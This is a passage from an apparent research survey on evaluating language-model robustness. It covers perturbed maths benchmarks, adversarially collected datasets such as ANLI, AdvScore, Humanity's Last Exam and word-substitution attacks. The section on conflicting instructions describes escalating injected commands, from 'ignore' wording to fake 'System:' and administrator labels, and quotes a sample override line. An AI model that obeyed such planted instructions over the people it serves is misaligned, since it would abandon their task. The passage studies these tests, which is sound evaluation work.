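| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the original | Compare it with new problems that need the same steps and have numbers of the same size |
| The new numbers make the arithmetic harder | Change only the names, or let a program do the calculations |
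| An added clause distracts the model | Give the model the same version with and without the clause |

GSM-Symbolic doesn't fully separate the effect of memorization from the effect of harder arithmetic. In the published template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. The original values were 62 and 14, so the template can't produce the original question, although Mirzadeh and colleagues report checking that the original values met every condition. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers across the whole test are larger than in the original questions.

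Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this change could lower accuracy by measuring how often two models made mistakes in addition. For the toy template, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point drop is most of the 5.9 points by which the model's accuracy fell on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, though one template may not represent the other 99. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated drop was only 0.8 points.

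Arithmetic seems to explain much less of Gemma2-9b's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the calculations from its written answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes three calculations and one error ruins the answer, the loss is

$$0.989^3 - 0.983^3 \approx 0.017$$

or about 2 points out of the 8 that the model lost.

Długosz and colleagues tested the effect of larger numbers directly. They gave each question a score for numerical load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it:

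$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

The original toy problem has a numerical load of 5.1, and the version with 60, 45, 72 and 300 has a load of 7.8. When they added numerical load to their statistical model, the difference between old and new problems was no longer significant for four of the eight affected language models. The difference may still exist, because numerical load and newness are correlated in this test, so including both makes each one's effect harder to estimate.

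The researchers also asked the models to write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran. Larger numbers then no longer predicted more errors. Phi-2's drop on the new problems was also no longer significant with either program format, though it had persisted when the researchers only reworded the prompt. Phi-2 had probably worked out the right steps but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

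Długosz and colleagues think reliance on learned patterns most likely explains the drop for Gemma2-9b, which was largely unaffected by the size of the numbers. Even for this model, the evidence is indirect, because the drop was significant only with the original prompt format. Five of the eight affected models showed no significant drop with any of the four alternative formats. Either memory of GSM8K's usual presentation or a general sensitivity to layout could produce that result.

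Changing only the names is an incomplete test of memorisation. Scores on the renamed problems were much closer to scores on the originals, which is evidence against memorisation of the exact wording. But a model that had memorised "14" as the answer to the toy problem would still be right after the child's name changed. Testing for memorised answers requires new numbers that are no harder to work with.

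### How irrelevant the added clause is

GSM-NoOp has a better control, because its problems come from the same templates as GSM-Symbolic's. GPT-4o scored 94.9% without the extra clause and 63.1% with it. Neither memory of the originals nor larger numbers can easily explain a 32-point difference. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the originals, and they consider this the most interesting result in the paper.

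Worked examples often failed to help. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem into the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, so that the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Llama3-8B scored about the same as before. It did no better when the eight examples were other problems whose solutions ignored such a clause. Some weaker models improved a great deal with solved versions of the same problem, and nobody has explained why.

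Some of the other problems have less clear answers than the kiwi problem. In one, Liam buys supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay "now, assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The stated prices are today's, so the 10% is irrelevant, but o1-preview wrongly subtracted it. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is \$60, since the donation doesn't change what anyone paid. Both OpenAI reasoning models compared the cost of only the food left after the donation and answered \$39.

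A careful reader might do the same. Someone who writes "if we plan to donate three loaves" in a question usually means the condition to affect the answer, and school problems rarely include unnecessary facts. Some of the 23 points that o1-preview lost on GSM-NoOp could therefore come from a reasonable reading of an odd question. To find out how many, researchers would have to give the problems to people. They could also tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant, as Ivanova and colleagues suggest. If that instruction restored most of the lost accuracy, the errors would have come mainly from misinterpreting the questions rather than from an inability to solve them.

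### Edits that change the problem's difficulty

Some rewrites change more than names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues added steps to a problem about the price of a phone call. In the original, a call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs \$31. In a harder version, the price drops again to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs \$24. A third version also takes 25% off any bill over \$10, so the call costs \$18.

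Across all the templates, two such additions lowered Gemma2-9b's score from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview's rose slightly from 92.7% to 94.0%. The longer problems have different answers and need more calculations, so even someone who always chose the right steps would make more mistakes on them. Calculation mistakes alone can't explain Gemma2-9b's drop, since about 97% of its calculations were still correct, but the longer problems also require more planning. The result shows that Gemma2-9b handles long problems badly, but not whether it understood the short ones.

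*MATH-Perturb*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two kinds of edit to competition mathematics problems. Simple edits leave the original solution method usable, while hard edits make it fail. An invented example is a problem that asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Changing the limit to 200 is a simple edit, because pairing still works. Asking for the sum of the *prime* numbers from 1 to 100 is a hard edit. The primes aren't evenly spaced, so pairing fails, and one has to find all 25 and add them up.

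A model that memorised the method could fail the hard edit by applying that method. But the prime version takes longer and gives more opportunities for error, so a lower score alone doesn't show memorisation. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. A model that answers 5,050 has probably used the old method, while one that answers 1,058 instead of 1,060 has probably used a suitable method and made a small mistake. Researchers could also compare the edited problem with an unrelated new problem that people find equally hard.

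Bedi and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options of multiple-choice medical questions instead of the questions themselves. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that had only learned to associate certain symptoms with a familiar answer would no longer find that answer in the list.

This edit, too, changes how hard the question is. A doctor who recognises the right treatment can normally choose it without thinking much about the alternatives. If that treatment is missing, the doctor has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. Many medical questions also ask for the *best* next step, and when that option is removed, the next best may be a defensible answer. A clinician therefore needs to check each edited question, and comparing doctors' scores on both versions would show how much difficulty the edit adds.

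Models might also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in ordinary tests. Adding it as a wrong option to the unaltered questions would help test this. A model that almost never chose it, whether it was right or wrong, would have a bias against the phrase regardless of what it knew about medicine.

### A graded test on the same 100 problems

The tests so far apply each change at one or two strengths. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, an August 2026 study by Samira Golsefid, applies seven kinds of change at up to five strengths each. It starts from the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model produced 5,673 variants of these, and 4,473 passed automatic checks.

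Golsefid weighted each answer by how much of the problem's text had changed. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m_i$ is the share of the text that changed, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

so heavily altered problems count for more. These are the results in percent, with plain accuracy in the first row:

| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
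|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The first five kinds of change barely affected the two strongest models, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. The other models were each vulnerable to particular changes. Irrelevant sentences and padding hurt gpt-4o-mini the most, while phi4-mini, a small model that anyone can run, handled both but not typing noise.

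These scores for irrelevant sentences look much better than those on GSM-NoOp, which starts from the same 100 problems. Golsefid's models are mostly newer, but the sentences also differ. In her test, a language model had to classify each added sentence as irrelevant, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote clauses that seemed to matter. The one model in both tests, gpt-4o-mini, did badly in each, scoring 54.1% on GSM-NoOp. We can't tell whether newer models have overcome the problem or her test is just easier without running the other three models on GSM-NoOp.

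### Conflicting instructions

All four models eventually failed when Golsefid added increasingly forceful instructions that conflicted with the problem. A model failed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its own score on unaltered problems. The instructions began as mild suggestions ("perhaps", "consider"), then hinted at a wrong calculation, then used words such as "ignore", and then became commands labelled "System:". At the highest level, they were presented as coming from an administrator. gpt-4o-mini failed at level 2 and phi4-mini at level 4, while the two strongest models did not fail until level 5.

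The scoring treats the original answer as still correct, which is doubtful at the higher levels. In an invented example with the form of Golsefid's level 3, a user writes out the toy problem and then adds "Ignore the question above and reply with 0." A helpful assistant would reply with 0 because that is what the user now wants, even though the number of balls in the tube hasn't changed. Marking that reply wrong tests whether the model disregards its user.

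Golsefid's test simply appends a conflicting sentence to the problem, and only a language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. The original answer would clearly be right if the added sentence came from someone with no authority over the task, for example if it were part of a web page that the user had asked the model to summarise. A fairer test would tell the model whose instructions to follow, mark where each sentence came from, and count an error only when the model followed the wrong source.

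Failures are easier to interpret when the added text makes only a mild suggestion. A user who wrongly suggests that one should perhaps multiply presumably still wants the right answer. gpt-4o-mini's failure at level 2, where the added text hints at a wrong operation, is therefore better evidence of a weakness than o4-mini's failure at level 5.

### Problems that have no answer

Golsefid's seventh kind of change makes the problem impossible to answer, so the correct response is to say that it can't be answered. The models scored from 92% to 95% when essential information was missing, but did much worse when the premise was impossible. An invented example is a child taking 55 sweets from a jar of 40. The three commercial models scored only 7% or 8% on these problems, because they usually carried out the calculation and returned a number. The weakest model overall, phi4-mini, scored 47%.

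The prompt may have encouraged this, since it instructed every model to give a final numerical answer. But the models still refused under the same prompt when information was missing, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. More likely, a missing number blocks the calculation while an impossible premise doesn't, so the model notices the impossible premise only if it compares its result with the situation.

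The scores also depend on gpt-4o-mini, which judged the responses to unanswerable problems and was also one of the models tested. Golsefid recommends checking a sample of its judgements against people's. Jia and Liang had people answer their altered questions, which gave them a standard for the models. The GSM-Symbolic paper and Golsefid's study include no comparable human scores, so it isn't known how often people would overlook an impossible premise in what looks like a routine exercise.

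The strongest models in these arithmetic results date from 2024 and 2025. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 2026 models. Its writer began the test after finding no follow-up work showing that the original failures had gone away.

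## Examples written by people to make a model fail

Researchers based the distractors and templates in the last section on guesses about what models get wrong. In adversarial data collection, people see how a model answers each example they write.

One forerunner was Build It Break It, a shared task that Ettinger and colleagues ran in 2017, using an idea from computer security. Teams of "builders" trained programs for language tasks such as judging sentiment, and teams of "breakers" made small edits to existing sentences to cause errors in those programs.

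### How people wrote Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the method to natural language inference. They paid online workers to go through these steps:

1. The writer gets a passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label such as "entailment".
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that deserves that label.
3. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
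4. If the model picks the target label, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds.
5. If the model picks another label, the writer explains why it may have failed, and two other people check the pair. If they disagree, a third person decides.

In one item, the passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer had to produce an entailment and wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model labeled it "neutral", but both checkers agreed with the writer.

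The test sets contain only examples on which people confirmed the model's error in this way. After each round, Nie and colleagues used the new examples to train a stronger model, then had people try to fool that model.

### Three rounds of scores

Writers in round 1 tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In rounds 2 and 3 they faced RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus fact-checking data and examples from the earlier rounds. Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and round 3 added passages from news, fiction, speech and how-to guides.

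These are the accuracies in percent. Guessing would score 33% on each round:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet, trained on all rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

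BERT scored 0% in round 1 because of how the test was made. The RoBERTa targets scored above zero because one copy of the model may correctly classify a pair that another gets wrong.

The writers' success rate is more informative. In round 1, BERT made confirmed errors on 18.3% of the examples they wrote. In round 3, the rate for Wikipedia passages was 6.9%. The models had become harder to fool, partly because RoBERTa had replaced BERT and partly because of the extra training data.

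RoBERTa may have learned little about inference from the later rounds, even after training on all three. A version given only the hypothesis scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, close to the version that was also given the passage. Much of RoBERTa's gain over guessing could therefore come from how writers phrased their hypotheses.

Larger models have since done better, but the test is still difficult for some of them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three rounds, Mistral Large 3 averaged 63.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 57.7%. The RoBERTa model trained on all rounds averaged 55.7%. GPT-4o was scored by a different method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. All three newer models scored 10 to 17 points lower on this test than on MNLI, although nobody wrote these items to fool them. None of them is among the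 strongest models of 2026, which may well score higher.

### A test made of one model's errors

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues presented Dynabench, a general platform where people can keep writing examples meant to make current models fail. According to its documentation, fixed benchmarks saturate, contain accidental patterns that models exploit, and tempt researchers to overfit. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that these problems are real but reject the remedy. They point out that if a model ever makes mistakes, anyone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%.

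Other models' scores on such a test depend on which errors they share with the target. If the test consists of the items that model $A$ gets wrong, the score of another model $M$ is

$$\Pr(M \text{ right} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = 1 - \frac{\Pr(M \text{ and } A \text{ both wrong})}{\Pr(A \text{ wrong})}$$

Suppose that $A$ gets 900 of 1,000 items right, and a tester makes a new test from the other 100. Here are some invented rivals:

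| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| C | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| D | 80% | 5 | 95% |

A model's score on the new items depends on how many of A's errors it shares as well as on its ability. B's errors are independent of A's, so B gets a tenth of the new items wrong, as it does elsewhere. C is as accurate as B overall but shares half of A's errors, so it scores 40 points lower. D makes twice as many mistakes overall as any of the others but scores highest, because it makes them on items that the test left out.

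Bowman and Dahl worry that this would reward researchers for building models that are "different without being better". For instance, a team could avoid training its model on the text used to train the target model, so that its own model makes different mistakes.

In the ANLI results, a model seems to do worse relative to other models on examples written to fool it. RoBERTa beats XLNet by six points on round 1, whose writers tried to fool BERT, and also does better on MNLI. On round 3, whose writers tried to fool RoBERTa, XLNet leads by almost four points, even though both models had the same training data. On round 2, the first-round BERT model scores 28.9%, while the RoBERTa model that the writers were trying to fool scores 19.3%, though RoBERTa is more accurate on MNLI.

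Bowman notes in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that the argument applies to people too. A careful reader would score 0% on a test made only of questions they had already got wrong, but nobody would conclude that they can't read.

### Rankings that depend on the target

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect across 18 models. Paying people to write a separate test against each model would have cost too much, so they mostly filtered existing tests. Their method trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on what remains.

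Filtering with stronger models made the test harder for nearly all models. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering.

Some of that reshuffling is probably noise, since a few items can move a model several places when all the models score between 35% and 45%. But noise should sometimes raise a model's rank, and filtering a test with a model's own pre-trained version never did. It almost always lowered the model's rank, usually by several places.

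Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests written by people. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the target, scored markedly lower. Their conclusions here are cautious because they had only two target models to examine. On a set of reading comprehension questions that people wrote against three models, the stronger models still tended to do better. They advise testers to evaluate many different models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the target's score.

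### Labels that careful people dispute

A model's answer can differ from the gold answer because the gold answer is wrong. A collection of the model's failures will include these cases too, and they make up a larger share of it as the model improves.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 20 have the wrong gold answer. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly makes 98 mistakes on the 980 sound questions. It is also marked wrong on 18 of the 20 faulty ones for giving the true answer, so about 16% of its apparent failures come from wrong gold answers. For a model that answers 98% of questions correctly, that share rises to half.

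ANLI used human checkers to filter out apparent model errors that they could not confirm. In round 1, BERT disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but people confirmed errors on only 18.3% of examples, so 38% of the apparent errors were unconfirmed. In rounds 2 and 3, which used stronger target models, about half were unconfirmed.

Checking works less well when there is no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most English speakers in the United States would say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Bowman and Dahl also cite a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several inference collections.

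Suppose 60% of careful readers would accept a writer's label and 40% would choose another. Under ANLI's rule, the label survives if two checkers accept it, or if one does and the third person agrees. With $p = 0.6$, the chance of that is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)p = 0.36 + 0.288 = 0.648$$

so nearly two thirds of such items would enter the test, and it would mark 40% of careful readers wrong on each.

One ANLI passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". The hypothesis says that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model answered "entailment", which is clearly wrong. The gold label is "contradiction", so an answer of "neutral" would also be scored as wrong. But one of the three checkers chose "neutral", presumably because the passage never says that melee weapons are useless at a distance.

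A linguist who read 500 items from each round judged only 3% or 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. That is reassuring, but one expert's judgment doesn't measure how much a larger group of readers would disagree. Phang and colleagues found clearer signs of this problem when they filtered SNLI and MNLI, which record five people's labels for each item. The stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed about the remaining items.

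### Whether the examples make good training data

Nie and colleagues also intended their examples for training. When they replaced some of RoBERTa's ordinary training pairs with the same number of ANLI pairs, its accuracy on round 1 rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its scores on SNLI and MNLI barely changed.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested whether such data help more generally in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All workers used the same pool of Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, and those in the first two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The researchers then trained three models on equal amounts of each kind of data.

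Training on the adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests. On an earlier set of questions written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model matched the gold answer exactly 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones.

On nine of 12 other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it. On biomedical questions, for example, it matched the gold answer 35.1% of the time with ordinary training questions and 23.5% with adversarial ones. One of the exceptions was DROP, whose creators had also rejected questions that models could answer.

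The questions that fooled BERT differed from the ordinary ones in subject as well as difficulty. In samples of the same size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this problem for tests, arguing that a test built from a model's errors leaves out the skills that model already has. A new model could be very bad at dates and lose few points on such a test.

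A random sample of all the questions people wrote to fool the model generally made better training data than only the questions that succeeded. Trying to fool a model may therefore lead people to write useful questions, but keeping only the successful ones loses some of the benefit.

These results conflict with Nie and colleagues' less than they seem to. Nie and colleagues mixed their examples with ordinary data and tested for harm mainly on datasets that the model had also trained on. When Kaushik and colleagues added adversarial questions to an existing training set, the disadvantage shrank on several datasets but didn't disappear. Phang and colleagues mention later work in which data from many successive rounds gave better results.

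### What the writers find

The best reason to use human writers is that they find failures nobody had listed. Someone designing a synonym test will probably not think of a crowd chanting a goose's name. In another ANLI item, the passage reports a journalist's assassination, and the hypothesis says that another person "laid waste" to him. The writer suspected that the model didn't recognise the phrase.

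The writers changed their tactics as the models changed. In each of the first two rounds, over 30% of the items a linguist read involved numbers, such as dates and ages. In round 3, under 20% did, and more items depended on word meanings or wordplay.

Fixed tests saturate quickly. Bowman and Dahl say the organisers of SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language tasks, had to leave out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human workers. Models soon mastered the remaining tasks. The designers of a saturated fixed test have to start again, while ANLI's creators could run another round.

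There is also some evidence that ANLI leaves less room for shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* deleted the nouns from test items and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. A model that still does well without the nouns must be relying on something other than the full meaning. GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage on MNLI but 26% on ANLI, and the other two models also kept less on ANLI.

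Bowman calls the method "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmarks, but he recommends it for analysing models and sees promise in using it to collect training data and to compare the robustness of a known group of models. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions in which people attack each system separately and the organisers compare how hard it was to find valid errors, so no model starts with a score of zero. The comparison would need the same writers, pay and number of attempts for every system, which ANLI's rounds didn't have.

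### Hard for models or hard for everyone

Confirmed labels show that an item has a defensible answer, but not that people find it easier than models do. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score, AdvScore, that compares the two. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that test-taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

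$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is skill, $\theta_j$ is difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly the question rewards skill. AdvScore starts from the margin, which is this chance for a skilled human minus the chance for a skilled model. "Skilled" means above average for the group.

Here are three invented questions for a human with skill 1 and a model with skill 0:

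| Question | $\gamma$ | $\theta$ | Human | Model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the model | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Hard for everyone | 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | 0 | any | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Sung and colleagues' example of an ambiguous question is "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. More skill doesn't help with it, so $\gamma$ is near zero and the margin vanishes. The full score also shrinks the margin when experts differ in their chances of success ($\delta_j$) and enlarges it when the question separates strong from weak test-takers ($\kappa_j$):

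$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\text{margin}_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

One study compared its own set of trivia questions, AdvQA, with three other collections, using answers from people and from ten models. AdvQA scored highest, at 0.31. One of its questions asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". An older trivia set, TrickMe, scored 0.13, having fallen steeply since 2020 as models improved. The other two, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, because skilled models now do better on them than skilled humans.

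AdvScore can therefore show when a collection has stopped being adversarial, which a low model score alone can't. It is less informative about single questions. The method gives each test-taker only one skill level, so if it rates the skilled humans above the skilled models, every question that rewards skill at all gets a positive margin. It can't show that people are better at one question and models at the next. It also needs many human answers. AdvQA ranks first partly because Sung and colleagues gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores.

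### Humanity's Last Exam

The same selection happens in tests of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, on subjects from category theory to the bones of hummingbirds. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first. They could submit it only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing.

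Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. Two rounds of expert review then reduced these to the final set. The models would have scored much higher on an exam made from all the questions the specialists first thought of.

When the benchmark launched in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. The highest score was 13.4%, for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design".

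Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to chance variation between runs. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, it will get the question wrong about four times out of five. A wrong answer lets the question into the exam, where the model still has a 20% chance of getting it right. The researchers left such questions in and warn that small changes in scores near zero don't show much progress.

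The launch scores are therefore poor evidence of how far those models were from expert knowledge in general, and they don't describe current models. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would score above 50% by the end of 2025. A later model's gain is easier to interpret than a low launch score, because contributors couldn't have chosen questions to defeat a model that didn't yet exist. Part of the gain may still come from the newer model making different errors from the models used to filter the questions.

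Most people would fail this exam too, since a typical question needs graduate training or very specific knowledge. A model that gets a question wrong may lack only a specialist's knowledge. ANLI's writers looked for sentences that an ordinary reader would understand and a model would not, so failing an ANLI item suggests a gap in ordinary reading.

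## Whether the tests agree with one another and with performance in use

People choosing a model usually have results from one or two kinds of test, and several earlier findings suggest caution in using these to predict how the model will do elsewhere. Whisper large was the best of nine speech recognisers under everyday noise but fourth under noise optimised for each recording. In *Brittlebench*, a single perturbation changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. Training on synthetic misspellings protected translation systems from real ones only when it included the right kinds of error.

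### Nineteen models on several kinds of test

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) compared these tests in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They searched 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 for the most used datasets, then fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on 13 of those datasets. All the models are weak by the standards of 2026, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

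The mildest test was a different dataset for the same task. In 14 pairings of datasets, at least one model scored over 90% on its own test set and lost no more than three points on the other dataset. Gupta and colleagues think researchers would learn little from further work on those pairings. Models still lost more than three points in almost all the pairings for checking factual claims and recognising paraphrases.

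For challenge sets, they considered only models that scored at least 85% on their ordinary test. The table gives the best score that any of these models reached, and how far it was from the same model's ordinary score (F1 for reading comprehension, accuracy for the rest):

| Task | Challenge set | Best score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Edited film reviews | 95.7 | −0.3 |
| Inference | Breaking NLI | 97.9 | +6.7 |
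| Inference | HANS, shared words | 98.9 | +6.8 |
| Inference | HANS, unbroken run | 70.3 | −21.9 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | −42.5 |
| Reading comprehension | AddSent | 84.1 | −9.7 |

The published table also gives 98.9 for HANS as a whole. That is impossible if no model scored above 72 on two of its three equal parts, so somebody probably copied the figure from another row.

The kinds of test gave fairly similar results for sentiment, where models did well on other datasets, challenge sets and contrast sets, and for reading comprehension, where models did badly on most of them. For inference, the results depended on the test. The table shows only the best model for each challenge set, so we can't tell from it whether one model would lead on all of them.

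CheckLists revealed weaknesses that ordinary scores did not show. All 19 models scored over 89% at spotting duplicate questions, but their accuracy was as low as 51% on a CheckList of 53 simple tests for the same task. On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well below a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10% when model size increased.

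Gupta and colleagues prompted one model, Flan-T5-11B, with contrast sets. It got many more of the original items right than complete groups of edited items, except on film reviews. Part of that gap would exist even if the edited items were no harder, because a group counts as correct only when every answer in it is right. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not improve the group score on any dataset.

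### Why the attack results were easy to overturn

Gupta and colleagues also ran five search-based attacks, including TextFooler, on models that classified news topics and inference pairs. They protected each model with a detector, a BERT network trained to recognise texts that TextFooler had altered. An attack on one of the $N$ items that the model first got right counted as a success only if it met three conditions:

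$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i') \neq y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[x_i' \text{ still deserves } y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{detector accepts } x_i']$$

The detector cut TextFooler's success rate against the largest GPT-2 model from 94.9% to 6% on inference pairs. DeepWordBug alters letters and was not used to train the detector, but its success rate still fell by 51.5 percentage points on inference pairs and 20.3 on news stories. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of genuine inference pairs and 0.8% of genuine news stories, so the protected system remained usable.

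Invalid changes explain much of the fall. GPT-4 judged that three of the five attacks had changed the correct label in about 40% of inference pairs, and that BAE had done so even more often. For news, the rate was between 11% and 32%. An estimated 10% to 20% of GPT-4's judgements were wrong, and each test used only 100 items, so a success rate as low as 6% is very uncertain.

The detector's success is weaker evidence because the attacks searched only for texts that would fool the classifier. Attacks designed to fool both programs might succeed much more often. The classifier itself is also as fragile as before, so the combined rate is useful to someone running both programs together but underestimates how often valid changes fool the classifier alone.

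### Clean accuracy as a guide to consistency

If models that are good at a task also handle altered inputs well, separate robustness tests may be unnecessary. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for roughly this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that varied the wording, the worked examples, the spacing or the sampling temperature. They counted a model as consistent on an item if all 24 of its answers agreed. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across models and datasets.

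Accuracy and consistency are bound to be related. If a model's errors were independent and its accuracy were $p$, it would get all 24 versions right with probability $p^{24}$, which is 38% when $p$ is 96%. On film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and 81% to 94% consistent, so their errors must have been concentrated on the same reviews.

But the 92.4% comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. Within a single task, accuracy sometimes doesn't predict consistency, which matters to someone choosing a model for that task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%. Two of the agents that Xu and colleagues tested scored equally on office tasks with clean inputs, but their scores fell by very different amounts when the inputs were altered.

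Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable enough to deploy on tasks they have mastered. Whether they are reliable enough depends on the application, since a model with 81% consistency gave more than one answer to nearly a fifth of the reviews. They also warn that their conclusions may not hold for strong adversarial attacks or models that use tools.

### Chosen and random edits at the same positions

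An attack usually does more damage than random noise, but simply comparing the two doesn't show why. The attack may have changed more words, changed more important words, or chosen more damaging replacements. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the choice of replacements in *How Perturbations Propagate*.

The experiment used 300 passages from Wikipedia and six small models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). For each passage, a program picked positions at random. At each position, it used the gradient of the loss, as in HotFlip, to list 50 promising replacement tokens, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For the control, the program put a randomly drawn token at every position the attack had changed, so the two altered passages differed only in the inserted tokens.

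Here the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, which had a loss of 3.92 on unaltered text:

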